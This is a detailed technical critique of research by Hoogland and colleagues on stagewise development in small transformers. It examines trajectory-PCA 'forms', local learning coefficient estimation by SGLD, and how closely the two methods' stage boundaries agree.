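To illustrate with the parabola, suppose the network outputs *t* on one input and 1 − *t*² on another. Suppose also that the correct answers are 1 and 0, respectively, and that the heuristic answer for the second input is 1.

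| *t* | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Squared distance from heuristic | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −3 | 16 | 18 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the second input, the network overshoots the correct answer, reaches the heuristic at *t* = 0 and then moves away from it. The squared distance from the heuristic is *t*⁴, so its curve is flat near the minimum. The total error falls throughout, at a rate of 2 when *t* = 0. A boundary in behaviour can therefore occur while the loss falls smoothly.

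The same example shows a difficulty in interpreting *Q*. The vertex of this curve is at the right time, but the centre of its osculating circle is (0, ½), so *Q* assigns the second input an output of ½, while the heuristic assigns it 1. The two potentials, *t*⁴ and ¼ + *t*⁴, both have flat bottoms, so a flat bottom doesn't identify the function the network was learning.

The toy model also assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Its derivation leads to a minimum of *E*, and Hoogland and colleagues then require that minimum to be flat to third order, without giving a mechanism that would make it so. The approximation also breaks down at the proposed boundary. If the network has learned the heuristic so well that no small parameter change would reduce *E*, the gradient of *E* is zero, so the heuristic no longer dominates the gradient on *J*. The model also uses squared error, whereas the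 language model was trained on the logarithm of a probability.

### What three plots require together

The definition of a form turns out to be much stricter than it looks. Write

*h*ₖ = (γₖ − *q*ₖ)²

for the squared distance between score *k* and its coordinate of *Q*. A vertex or cusp in the plot of scores 1 and 2 means that the first three derivatives of *h*₁ + *h*₂ are zero at *t*₀. The other two plots give the same condition for *h*₁ + *h*₃ and *h*₂ + *h*₃. Adding the conditions for the two sums that contain *h*₁ and subtracting the third leaves 2*h*₁. So the first three derivatives of *h*₁ are zero by themselves, and the same holds for *h*₂ and *h*₃.

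Hoogland and colleagues derive this result too, by a slightly different subtraction. Written out for each score, the conditions are

(γₖ − *q*ₖ)γₖ′ = 0,

γₖ′² + (γₖ − *q*ₖ)γₖ″ = 0,

3γₖ′γₖ″ + (γₖ − *q*ₖ)γₖ‴ = 0.

By the first equation, each score is either momentarily stationary or equal to *q*ₖ. If it equals *q*ₖ, the second equation reduces to γₖ′² = 0, so the score is stationary in that case too. All three scores must therefore be stationary at once, so the whole curve stops. Hoogland and colleagues report seeing such stops only in some projections of the trajectory, not in the full trajectory. By their equations, none of the forms they found satisfies the definition exactly.

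They missed this because they tested only the first equation. They set aside the scores that had a turning point nearby and compared the rest with *q*ₖ. The pairs were 45 and 45, 64 and 61, and 68 and 63 in the regression model, and 109 and 99, −31 and −21, and 33 and 33 in the language model. These are fairly close matches on axes that span several hundred units. But the scores they compared were still moving, because they had no turning point nearby, and if a moving score equals *q*ₖ, the second equation fails.

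A simple curve shows what they probably saw. Suppose scores 1 and 2 both turn at *t* = 0 while score 3 moves steadily:

γ(*t*) = (½*at*², ½*bt*², *ct*).

In the plot of scores 1 and 2, the curve runs to a point and back, which looks like a cusp at (0, 0). In each of the other two plots it is a parabola, and the osculating circles at the vertices have radii *c*²/*a* and *c*²/*b*. The centres are one radius from the curve, so all three plots give *q*₃ = 0, but their values for *q*₁ and *q*₂ differ by the radii. If the turn is tight, the differences are small and the plots seem to give a single *Q*. Score 3 also matches *q*₃ exactly while moving at full speed, so this curve would pass the paper's numerical check.

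The comparisons fit this account well. Hoogland and colleagues compared only one score in four of the five forms with published coordinates, which implies that the other two scores were near turning points. They compared two scores in the fifth form.

### What contact of order 4 means in three dimensions

The paper's appendix also defines a form as a time at which the three-dimensional curve has contact of order 4 with a sphere centered at *Q*. This second definition is too weak rather than too strict. Hoogland and colleagues correctly prove that features in all three plots with a common *Q* imply this contact, but the converse is false because almost every point on a space curve has contact of order 4 with some sphere.

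To see why, let *D* = γ(*t*₀) − *Q*. Setting the first three derivatives of the squared distance to zero gives

*D* · γ′ = 0,

*D* · γ″ = −|γ′|²,

*D* · γ‴ = −3γ′ · γ″.

These are three linear equations for the three unknown coordinates of *D*. They have exactly one solution unless the three derivatives of γ lie in a common plane. For a plane curve there are only two unknowns, so all three equations can be satisfied only at special points. In three dimensions they can usually be satisfied, so Uribe-Vargas requires contact of order 5 for a vertex of a space curve, and in general two more than the number of dimensions.

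A helix makes the problem plain. The curve (cos *t*, sin *t*, *t*) winds upwards at a constant rate, and every part of it looks like every other part, so it can't contain a boundary. At *t* = 0, its squared distance from (−1, 0, 0) is

2 + 2cos *t* + *t*² ≈ 4 + *t*⁴/12.

The first three derivatives are zero, so *t* = 0 is a form under the second definition, and its potential even has a flat bottom. By symmetry, the same is true of every other point on the helix.

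A free random walk also passes the flat-bottom test. Its first three scores are proportional to cos(π*t*/*T*), ½cos(2π*t*/*T*) and ⅓cos(3π*t*/*T*). A third of the way through the run, the equations give *Q* = (1, −3/4, 5/12). The squared distance from the three scores to *Q* stays between 1.06 and 1.08 from 25% to 42% of the run, and is 6.1 at the end. Hoogland and colleagues measured distance in the whole of function space, which includes the other components. For the random walk, including them raises the variation over the same stretch to about 1% of the full range, which would still look flat on a plot whose vertical axis covers that range.

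### The condition for a cusp

The paper's definition of a cusp is also wrong, because it requires both the velocity γ′ and the acceleration γ″ to be zero. The ordinary cusp (*t*², *t*³) has zero velocity at *t* = 0, but its acceleration there is (2, 0), so the definition excludes it. The definition also excludes the cusp on the evolute of the paper's own parabola, where the acceleration is (0, −6).

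Hoogland and colleagues justify the definition with a lemma stating that a curve has contact of order 4 with the squared distance from one of its own points exactly when γ′ and γ″ are both zero there. The ordinary cusp is a counterexample, because its squared distance is *t*⁴ + *t*⁶, which already has contact of order 4, although γ″ is not zero. The proof mistakenly sets the first four derivatives of the squared distance to zero, which is the condition for order 5. Order 4 requires only the first three to be zero, and γ′ = 0 is enough for that.

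The stricter condition also tends to select the wrong shape. If γ′ and γ″ are zero and γ‴ isn't, the curve slows to a stop and then continues in the same direction, as (*t*³, *t*⁴) does, whereas at an ordinary cusp it reverses direction. The mistake did little harm because Hoogland and colleagues looked for jumps in the curve's direction and did not test derivatives.

### A usable approximation

Although the exact definitions fail, a candidate boundary can be defined more loosely as a time when the trajectory changes direction within a short distance, so that all three plots have a tight bend or a sharp point at nearly the same step. The osculating circles at a tight bend are small, so their centres lie close to the curve and the three plots give roughly the same *Q*. How tight the bend has to be is a matter of choice, but a sensible scale is the distance the network covers in one width of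 the smoothing kernel, because smoothing gives even a perfectly sharp corner a radius of about that size.

This suggests testing for sharp corners by narrowing the kernel. If the path has a corner, the circles should shrink and their centres should move towards the curve. If the path bends gradually, the circles should settle at a fixed size once the kernel is narrow enough. Finding tight bends does not require the three plots, since the curvature of the three-dimensional curve can be calculated directly as |γ′ × γ″|/|γ′|³.

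Simultaneous turning points are better evidence against random motion than vertices or flat bottoms. In a high-dimensional random walk, even one whose steps change in length, the single turn of the second score always falls between the two turns of the third, so no two of the first three scores can turn at exactly the same time. The near-coincidences in four of the five forms are therefore more informative than the paper's other checks, but their weight depends on how close two turns must be to count as simultaneous, and the paper sets no tolerance. A random walk that makes most of its movement early can also have its turning points close together in a small part of the run.

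Hoogland and colleagues knew that PCA can mislead. Citing Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein among others, they treat Lissajous curves as the null hypothesis and say that a turning point alone does not establish an important event. They plotted their scores next to those of a simulated random walk with 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and found that many of the trained networks' scores looked like sine waves for only part of training. The simulated walk took equal steps, so the comparison left out walks that slow down, whose stretched waves also look irregular on an even time axis.

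Hoogland and colleagues gave three reasons to think that none of their forms is a smoothing artefact: the plots agree with each other, the unsmoothed potentials have flat bottoms, and the scores meet numerical conditions. They considered these together to be strong evidence. Agreement between plots helps mainly against noise in a single score. The other two reasons are weaker, because a random walk can also produce flat bottoms and an ordinary bend can meet the numerical conditions. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that the trajectories had bends that showed in several components at once.

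They had used the forms only to corroborate boundaries they located with the local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss is near the network's current parameters. A later version of the paper, retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), still refers to Waddington and Thom but defines its stages by the local learning coefficient alone. In later work, Carroll and colleagues kept trajectory PCA and the score curves but left out vertices and forms.

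## The local learning coefficient and the stages it marks

Trajectory PCA compares a network's outputs at different times, while the local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a single checkpoint using the losses of nearby networks in parameter space. The LLC is low when many small changes to the parameters leave the loss almost unchanged, a property called degeneracy. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a measure of complexity for neural networks, building on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models in which different parameter settings can give the same predictions.

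### Volume near a minimum

Let *w*\* be a local minimum of the loss ℓ, averaged over the whole data distribution. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds ℓ(*w*\*) by at most ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε<sup>λ</sup> (ln 1/ε)<sup>*m*−1</sup>,

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is the LLC, and *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity, which equals 1 in the examples below.

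With a single parameter and a loss of *w*², the loss is at most ε when |*w*| ≤ ε<sup>1/2</sup>, so λ is ½. With a loss of *w*⁴, the bound on |*w*| is ε<sup>1/4</sup>, so λ is ¼. The range of an unused parameter does not shrink with ε, so it contributes 0. When the loss is a sum of such terms, their contributions add. A quadratic loss in *d* dimensions stays below ε inside a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε<sup>*d*/2</sup>, so its LLC is *d*/2.

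Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the revised version of their paper, give these values:

| Loss near the minimum | LLC |
|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃² | 3/2 |
| *w*₁² + *w*₂², with *w*₃ unused | 1 |
| *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ | 1 |
| *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ | 1/2 |
| *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ | 1/4 |

The second and third losses have the same LLC for different reasons, so the value alone does not identify which parameters are free. It also does not measure the width of the basin. Replacing *w*² with 100*w*² makes the low-loss interval ten times narrower at every ε, which changes *c* but leaves λ at ½. The last two losses have second derivatives of zero at the minimum, so their Hessians (matrices of second derivatives) are identical there, although one LLC is twice the other.

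### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in three million dimensions directly, but random sampling can recover the exponent. Suppose one draws parameter settings near *w*\* with probability proportional to exp(−*n*βℓ(*w*)), where *n* is the number of training samples and β is an inverse temperature. Let *e* be the amount by which a draw's loss exceeds the minimum. The volume with excess loss close to *e* is proportional to *e*<sup>λ−1</sup>, if we ignore the logarithm, so *e* has a probability density proportional to

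*e*<sup>λ−1</sup> exp(−*n*β*e*).

This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/*n*β. Multiplying the average excess loss by *n*β therefore gives λ, which leads to the estimator

λ̂ = *n*β (E[ℓₙ(*w*)] − ℓₙ(*w*\*)),

where ℓₙ is the loss on a finite sample of data and E is the average over the draws. To keep the draws near the checkpoint, the distribution includes a penalty on distance, which makes the probability proportional to

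exp(−*n*βℓₙ(*w*) − γ‖*w* − *w*\*‖²/2).

The number γ is the localisation strength. The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start a chain at the checkpoint.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small random batch, and take a step that combines *n*β times the downhill direction with a pull back towards the checkpoint of strength γ.
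3. Add Gaussian noise to every parameter, with a variance equal to the step size.
4. Record the batch loss and repeat from step 2. Finally, average the losses over all steps and chains, subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by *n*β.

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. For the regression model, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each.

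The penalty changes what the estimate measures. For a loss of *hw*²/2 in one direction, where *h* is the curvature, the average works out exactly, and the direction contributes

½ · *n*β*h* / (*n*β*h* + γ).

A direction contributes almost ½ to the estimate if its curvature is far above γ/*n*β, and almost nothing if it is far below. This threshold was about 4.6 for the language model (*n*β = 21.7, γ = 100) and 0.2 for the regression model (*n*β = 66.7, γ = 13.3). The estimate therefore depends on curvature, unlike the true LLC. A quadratic minimum in the language model's 3,355,016 dimensions would have an LLC of about 1.7 million, whereas the plotted estimates are around 100. Some of that gap comes from degeneracy and some from the penalty.

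The theoretically recommended value is *n*β = *n*/ln *n*, which is about 324,000 for the language model's 5 million training sequences. Hoogland and colleagues found that such a large value forces the sampler to take tiny steps, so the chains must be much longer. They replaced *n* with the batch size of 100, which gives 21.7. The same rule would give 148 for the regression model, more than twice the value they list. At a lower *n*β, the draws spread further from the checkpoint, so the estimate describes a wider neighbourhood than it would at the recommended value.

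### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition assumes that *w*\* is a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. If the loss has a slope *g* and no curvature, the draws centre on a point *n*β*g*/γ downhill from the checkpoint, and the estimate is −(*n*β*g*)²/γ, even though the true LLC can never be negative. A larger γ makes this error smaller but also pushes more directions below the dividing line. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the same compromise, saying that γ should allow for the volume around the minimum while excluding other minima nearby.

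Hoogland and colleagues admitted in the first version of their paper that the method goes beyond what its theory justifies. They defend it by citing tests in which Lau and colleagues recovered the correct values at parameters found by ordinary training, and a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which estimates away from minima looked sensible. They also report that estimates were stable throughout their own runs, given enough localisation. This stability is weak support, because strong enough localisation stabilises a chain wherever it starts.

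They suggest that the estimate may be the LLC of some other function, for which the checkpoint is a critical point. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) partly supports this idea with a theorem comparing two SGLD chains that have identical noise, one using the real data distribution and the other a modified one. If the two distributions give nearly the same gradients in the region, the chains probably stay close together. The estimate then describes the modified distribution about as well as the real one, and the checkpoint could be a minimum for a simplified distribution. However, the theorem requires every curvature to be smaller than γ/*n*β. By the formula above, each direction then contributes less than ¼, so the theorem covers only chains in which the pull outweighs the loss everywhere.

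*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) replaces the loss with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much a perturbed network's predictions differ from the original's. The divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum. The paper calls the localising penalty ad hoc, and its own estimate of local volume needs only a few samples.

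### The plateau rule

The reason for expecting plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics. When a model has seen *n* samples, the posterior probability concentrates on the region of parameter space with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

*n*ℓ + λ ln *n*.

Suppose one solution has an LLC of 10, and another has an LLC of 60 but a loss 0.1 lower. The posterior concentrates on the simpler solution until 0.1*n* exceeds 50 ln *n*, at about 4,200 samples, and then moves to the more complex one. The LLC would stay level while the posterior stayed at one solution and rise when the posterior moved. Hoogland and colleagues apply this reasoning to training by analogy, since gradient descent is not Bayesian inference.

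To find boundaries, they fit a Gaussian process, a flexible smooth curve, to the LLC estimates over training and calculate its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step. They mark a boundary at any checkpoint where this slope is zero, or where its absolute value is below a chosen tolerance and at a local minimum.

Four choices affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of *t* or log *t*, and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further human judgement. The slope in log *t* is *t* times the slope in *t*, so for a given fitted curve both are zero at the same steps, and the time scale affects only which slopes count as near zero. For example, an LLC that rises by 1 per 1,000 steps has a slope in log *t* of 1 at step 1,000 and of 100 at step 100,000.

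The boundaries found depend a good deal on the tolerance. The LLC's slope must cross zero where the LLC switches between rising and falling, but it need not cross zero between two stages that both rise or both fall. Four of the eight boundaries in the two models are between stages that move in the same direction. With a looser tolerance, Hoogland and colleagues found four more candidates in the regression model, at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000, which would double its number of boundaries.

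### The ten stages

The language model has two layers of attention heads and none of the other processing layers usual in transformers. The rule divided the training runs of the language model and the regression model into five stages each.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
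| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Token positions and common sequences |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First half of the induction mechanism |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads, in-context learning |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The best guess without context |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Specialisation to typical inputs |
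| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Further specialisation |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

For LM1, the researchers counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data, then measured the cross-entropy between these bigram frequencies and the model's predictions. The cross-entropy was lowest at the end of the stage, when it was 0.3 nats above the theoretical minimum. Until then, setting the parameters that encode token positions to zero made no noticeable difference. From step 900 onwards, doing so raised the loss.

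The model learned longer sequences next. For each length, the researchers took 1,000 common sequences and divided the model's usual loss at the last position by its loss on the last token of these sequences. During LM2, this ratio rose to several times its baseline of 1 for sequences of three and four tokens.

An induction head in the second layer depends on a previous-token head in the first, which attends to the previous token and so records what each token followed. On random sequences, two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token during LM3 and LM4. During LM4, two second-layer heads acquired the induction pattern, and the model's in-context learning improved. But these second-layer heads had started to read the output of first-layer heads near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed. The mechanism therefore formed over three stages.

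A one-layer language model also reached its best bigram score, started to use positions and improved on common sequences at step 900. In this model, however, step 900 is the second LLC boundary, because the LLC fell between steps 400 and 900. In the other model, the same change in behaviour came at the end of a rise in the LLC. The researchers did not investigate the one-layer model's fall.

In the regression model, the average linear rule is zero, so the best prediction without context is also zero. The average squared prediction fell to 0.1 shortly after LR1, below the noise variance of 0.125. The researchers also trained models on a fixed set of rules whose average was not exactly zero. These models' predictions came closer to the average rule's predictions than to zero, so they had learned the average of the rules they had seen.

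In-context learning emerged during the first half of LR2. At first the model improved on early examples and temporarily got worse on later ones. During LR3 and LR4 it continued to improve on typical sequences but got worse on unusually large inputs. Over the same period, many weights in its final layer normalisation, a step that rescales the network's internal signals, went to zero. In LR4 this collapse spread to earlier layers. Training included no weight decay or other explicit pressure towards small weights.

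Collapsed weights could explain why the LLC fell. If the network multiplies a signal by zero and adds nothing to it, the parameters that read the signal have no effect and contribute nothing to the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues only conjecture that this explains part of the fall, because the argument requires weights of exactly zero. They have no comparable explanation for LM3. The Bayesian picture doesn't help explain the fall, because when two solutions have equal loss, the simpler one has the lower free energy at every *n*, so the posterior should not have favoured the complex one first.

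The researchers looked for these changes after locating the boundaries, which makes a match easier to find. The bigram minimum and the induction pattern are still good evidence, because each test measures a specific skill or mechanism that other work had already described.

### How much of the LLC curve is the loss curve

The estimator subtracts the network's loss from the average loss of the draws, so a fall in the network's loss raises the estimate even if the average stays the same. The published figures are enough to separate the two parts, because the change in the average loss of the draws equals the change in the LLC divided by *n*β, plus the change in the network's loss.

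| Stage | Change in the network's loss | Change in the draws' average loss |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | −2.33 | −1.11 |
| LM2 | −1.22 | −0.18 |
| LM3 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| LM4 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| LM5 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| LR1 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | −2.21 | +0.02 |
| LR3 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| LR4 | −0.05 | −0.71 |
| LR5 | −0.03 | +0.02 |

In LR1 and LR2, the network's loss fell by 2.53 in total while the draws' average loss hardly changed, apparently because the draws were so far from the checkpoint that they lost all of the improvement. The LLC therefore rose by almost exactly 66.7 times the fall in the loss. This fits the researchers' remark that the boundaries at the ends of LR1 and LR2 are clearly visible in the loss. The LLC's rise in LM4, and most of its rise in LM2, happened for the same reason.

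The stages with a falling LLC are more informative. In LR4, the network's loss fell by only 0.05, while that of its perturbed copies fell by 0.71. The network had become much more tolerant of noise in its parameters, which its loss curve does not show.

The slope of the LLC is zero when the two losses change at the same rate, so a plateau can be interpreted without referring to minima. This also suggests applying the plateau rule to the loss curve itself as a control, which the paper does not do. Still, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the LLC can distinguish models trained under different settings even when their training losses are similar.

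### Repeated runs, sampler settings and cost

Hoogland and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds. All five language runs showed LM1 to LM4, and in three of them LM5 split in two. All five regression runs showed LR1 to LR5 with little variation. This consistency matters because some of the changes are small compared with the noise. Repeating the LLC estimates for the regression model with different random numbers gave a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training, which is more than the LLC's total rise during LR5. The researchers used the same random numbers at every checkpoint to get smoother curves, because errors shared by neighbouring checkpoints then cancel when the slope is calculated.

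*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated the LLC of one trained model under many sampler settings and found that the estimate varied log-linearly with γ. The formula for a quadratic direction implies such a relationship if the curvatures span many orders of magnitude. The paper concludes that estimates are comparable only when the settings stay the same. The settings stay fixed within a single run, so the plateau rule can still work when the overall level of the estimates is wrong. It can fail if the error changes during training, as it would if the slope *g* or the spread of curvatures changed.

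The other weakness is the step size. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests steps from 0.0001 to 0.003 and reports that standard SGLD can give plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning. A version that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients gave more consistent LLC curves over training. When the step was too large, this version failed with invalid numbers, which are easy to notice. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a sampler of this kind to apply the method to reinforcement learning.

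Sampling takes a lot of compute. The language model took about 6 hours to train on an A100 graphics processor, and its LLC curve took about 200. The additional language runs used fewer chains and took about 2 hours each on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The regression curves took up to 72 processor-hours per run. Carroll and colleagues later needed only about one TPU-hour per run for similar models, with *n*β = 30 and γ = 0.01. A pull this weak would take about 4 million steps to balance the noise, but their chains had 4,000 steps. The length of the chain therefore limited how far the draws spread in flat directions, so their values are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

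### Comparison with the Hessian

Hoogland and colleagues checked whether the Hessian, a more familiar description of a loss landscape than the LLC, showed the same stages. Over the regression run, they tracked its largest eigenvalues and its trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Curvature and the LLC rose together early in LR2. From about step 20,000 curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and at about step 120,000 curvature began to rise again.

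The first version of the paper reports that the Hessian measures did not show two of the four boundaries, and the revised version reports three. The count depends on what qualifies as a match. Hoogland and colleagues noted plateaus in the Hessian measures near steps 20,000 and 120,000. The plateau near 120,000 is close to the boundary at 126,000. The one near 20,000 is close to the candidate boundary at 23,000, which appears in the LLC only under the looser tolerance. A fair comparison would apply the same smoothing and tolerance to the LLC and the Hessian measures.

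There is still a good reason for the trace and the LLC estimate to differ. A direction with a curvature of 1,000 adds 1,000 to the trace but at most ½ to the LLC estimate. A few steep directions can therefore dominate the trace, while the LLC responds to changes in many moderately curved ones.

### Coefficients for parts of a network

Hoogland and colleagues expect a single LLC for the whole network to show only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning. In 2025 Wang and colleagues introduced refined LLCs, which narrow the measurement in two ways. For a weight-refined LLC, the sampler varies only the parameters of one component, such as an attention head. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a different set of data, such as computer code alone.

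Refined LLCs do not add up to the LLC of the network. If the loss is (*w*₁ + *w*₂)², each parameter on its own has an LLC of ½, but so does the pair, because changes that keep the sum constant leave the loss unchanged. A rise in one head's curve may therefore not appear in the whole network's curve. Applying the plateau rule to each head separately would give every head its own stages, which need not begin or end together. *From Global to Local* compared samplers using weight-refined LLCs of single heads across training, so its warning about step size applies directly to these curves.

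## How far the two sets of stage boundaries agree

Hoogland and colleagues found eight boundaries with the LLC and six forms with trajectory PCA, and they paired five of the forms with boundaries. The table gives each offset relative to the LLC boundary. A form's range of influence is the stretch of training during which the researchers judged that the network circled the form's point *Q* at a nearly constant distance.

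| Boundary | LLC | Form | Offset in steps | Relative offset | Range of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1–LM2 | 900 | none | | | |
| LM2–LM3 | 6,500 | 7,000 | +500 | +8% | 6,500–10,000 |
| LM3–LM4 | 8,500 | none | | | |
| LM4–LM5 | 17,000 | 17,700 | +700 | +4% | 17,500–25,000 |
| LR1–LR2 | 1,000 | 2,500 | +1,500 | +150% | 1,800–2,600 |
| LR2–LR3 | 40,000 | 34,500 | −5,500 | −14% | 30,000–40,000 |
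| LR3–LR4 | 126,000 | 106,100 | −19,900 | −16% | 90,000–125,000 |
| none | none | 168,900 | | | 150,000–190,000 |
| LR4–LR5 | 320,000 | none | | | |

The language model's two forms come shortly after their boundaries. The regression model's forms match less closely. The first comes after its boundary by more than the length of LR1, and the next two come before theirs. The fourth form, at step 168,900, comes 34% after one boundary and 47% before the next, so it matches neither.

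Some of these offsets are close to the limits of measurement. The researchers estimated the regression model's LLC at 190 checkpoints, 100 of which were spaced 5,000 steps apart. The offset at step 40,000 is therefore about one checkpoint interval, and the one at step 126,000 is about four. At step 1,000, smoothing the scores limits the precision, because the kernel was probably about 1,500 steps wide there.

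The LLC boundaries at steps 900, 8,500 and 320,000 have no form of their own. The gap at 320,000 means little, because the researchers did not look for forms in LM5 or LR5, which make up 66% and 36% of their respective runs, and they plotted the regression scores only up to step 300,000. The boundary at 900 may be too early to show in the smoothed curve. The boundary at 8,500 is a clearer mismatch. It lies inside the first form's range of influence, which covers all of LM3, so the trajectory has one bend where the LLC has two boundaries. The form could mark LM3 as a whole just as well as its start.

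The ranges of influence do not make the two sets of boundaries agree more closely. Of the five paired boundaries, two lie exactly on the edge of their form's range and three lie outside it. The only boundary well inside a range is the unpaired one at 8,500.

### The fourth form and the substages

To account for the fourth form, the researchers used the four extra candidate boundaries that the LLC gives under a looser tolerance. These boundaries divide LR2 into three substages and LR3 and LR4 into two each.

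| Substage | Ends at step | What changed | Form inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR2a | 7,500 | In-context learning appeared | 2,500 |
| LR2b | 23,000 | Embeddings and attention patterns began to collapse | none |
| LR2c | 40,000 | Normalisation weights began to collapse | 34,500 |
| LR3a | 80,000 | Predictions on unusually large inputs began to worsen | none |
| LR3b | 126,000 | The first normalisation weights reached zero | 106,100 |
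| LR4a | 220,000 | The collapse spread to earlier layers | 168,900 |
| LR4b | 320,000 | The collapse finished | none |

Some independent evidence supports the substages. Around step 23,000, the model stopped getting better at using the later examples in a sequence but continued to improve on the early ones. Its behavior on inputs of unusual size also changed qualitatively at about that step. That behavior had also changed at about step 4,000, well before the candidate boundary at 7,500.

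Hoogland and colleagues write that trajectory PCA corroborates some of the substages, but they use a different standard than for the main stages. For the main stages, they counted a form as support if it was near a boundary. For the substages, they only note which interval each form falls into, and any step between 1,000 and 320,000 falls into one. None of the four forms is near a new candidate boundary. The closest pair, 168,900 and 220,000, differs by 23%, and the fourth form is almost exactly in the middle of LR4a. Its place in that substage does not explain why the trajectory bends there.

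### What the language model's forms contained

A form can match a stage in content as well as in time. The point *Q* has a value for each of the 10,000 tokens whose logits make up the language model's trajectory. The researchers converted these values to z-scores and examined the tokens with the most extreme scores. They report no such analysis for the regression model's forms.

The form at step 7,000 mostly took its highest values where the next token in a text begins with a space, and so starts a new word, and its lowest where the next token continues a word. The researchers confirmed the pattern by plotting the share of next tokens that begin with a space against the standardised value. They summarise the form as a heuristic for keeping words short.

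This fits LM2, in which the model learned common sequences. To make their test sequences, the researchers split entries from the larger vocabulary of GPT-2, an earlier language model, into their own model's smaller tokens. Many of the sequences were therefore whole words in pieces, so learning them meant learning where words continue.

However, the content is not specific to step 7,000. The form's coordinates on the three components are (99, −5, 14), so 98% of its squared length lies along the first component. This is why the form resembles that component in the plots, as the researchers noticed. The first component summarises the whole run, and almost any point far out along it would have given the same list of tokens. Moreover, the first score fell from 109 at the first form to −31 at the second, so the model was moving away from the pattern that the form describes.

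The form at step 17,700 is more informative. Its coordinates are (−21, 33, 30), so no single component dominates. The researchers looked for repeats, in which a pair of tokens from earlier in the text occurs again. Induction heads complete these patterns. In one example, the name "Europa" recurs after 56 tokens. The researchers took all values more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, counted how many belonged to repeats within a given distance, up to 300 tokens, and compared this with the rate among all tokens. This measure distinguished the form from the second component, the component it most resembles.

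The form comes at the end of LM4, the stage in which induction heads developed, so its content and timing point to the same change. This is the best evidence that a form can mark a real boundary, but it is weakened because repeats were common among the lowest values as well as the highest. The first five low examples were all repeats of a placeholder for unreadable characters. The form therefore separates repeats from other text without consistently favouring the token that completes them.

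Hoogland and colleagues identify a vertex of the first form with the turn that Olsson and colleagues saw in the scores of their own models, but the second form is the better counterpart in both content and timing. The turn came as induction heads formed, between 1 and 3 billion tokens into training for the small models. At 102,400 tokens per step, the language model had seen about 0.7 billion tokens at its first form and 1.8 billion at its second. The models differed in size and vocabulary, so the token counts are only a rough guide.

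### How much the matches prove

The researchers used the LLC to find boundaries and then the forms to corroborate them, so the two searches were not independent. They located vertices by eye, and their published plots colour each trajectory by LLC stage. They counted a form near the end of a stage as further evidence for the boundary, but they did not define "near" in advance, and they did not count a boundary without a form against the method.

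A rough calculation shows how easily such matches could arise by chance. Both forms in the language model fall within 8% of a boundary. Windows of that width around the four boundaries cover about 18% of the first 30,000 steps, so two forms placed at random in that stretch would both land in a window about 3% of the time. In the regression model, two of the four forms fall within 16% of a boundary. Windows of that width cover 28% of the first 300,000 steps, so at least two of four forms placed at random there would land in a window about a third of the time. If the four forms were instead spread evenly in log time from step 1,000, this would happen about 12% of the time.

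These figures flatter the method, because I would have had to choose the windows before seeing the results for them to be proper probabilities.

 The widths of the windows come from the offsets themselves.

The checks on score values are similarly loose. At both of the language model's forms, the first score differed from the corresponding coordinate of *Q* by 10 (109 against 99 at the first form). This score changed by 140 over the 10,700 steps between the two forms, so at the average rate a difference of 10 corresponds to roughly 760 steps of training. That is slightly more than the 500 and 700 steps separating the forms from the LLC boundaries.

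Repeated runs would be a better test, because if the forms and the LLC boundaries mark the same events, they should move together from run to run. Hoogland and colleagues later published LLC curves for five seeds, but they reported the forms for only one run of each model.

### Comparison with a random walk

The language model's first three principal components explain 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance, close to the 61%, 15% and 7% for a random walk with equal steps. The regression model's second component, however, explains only 8%.

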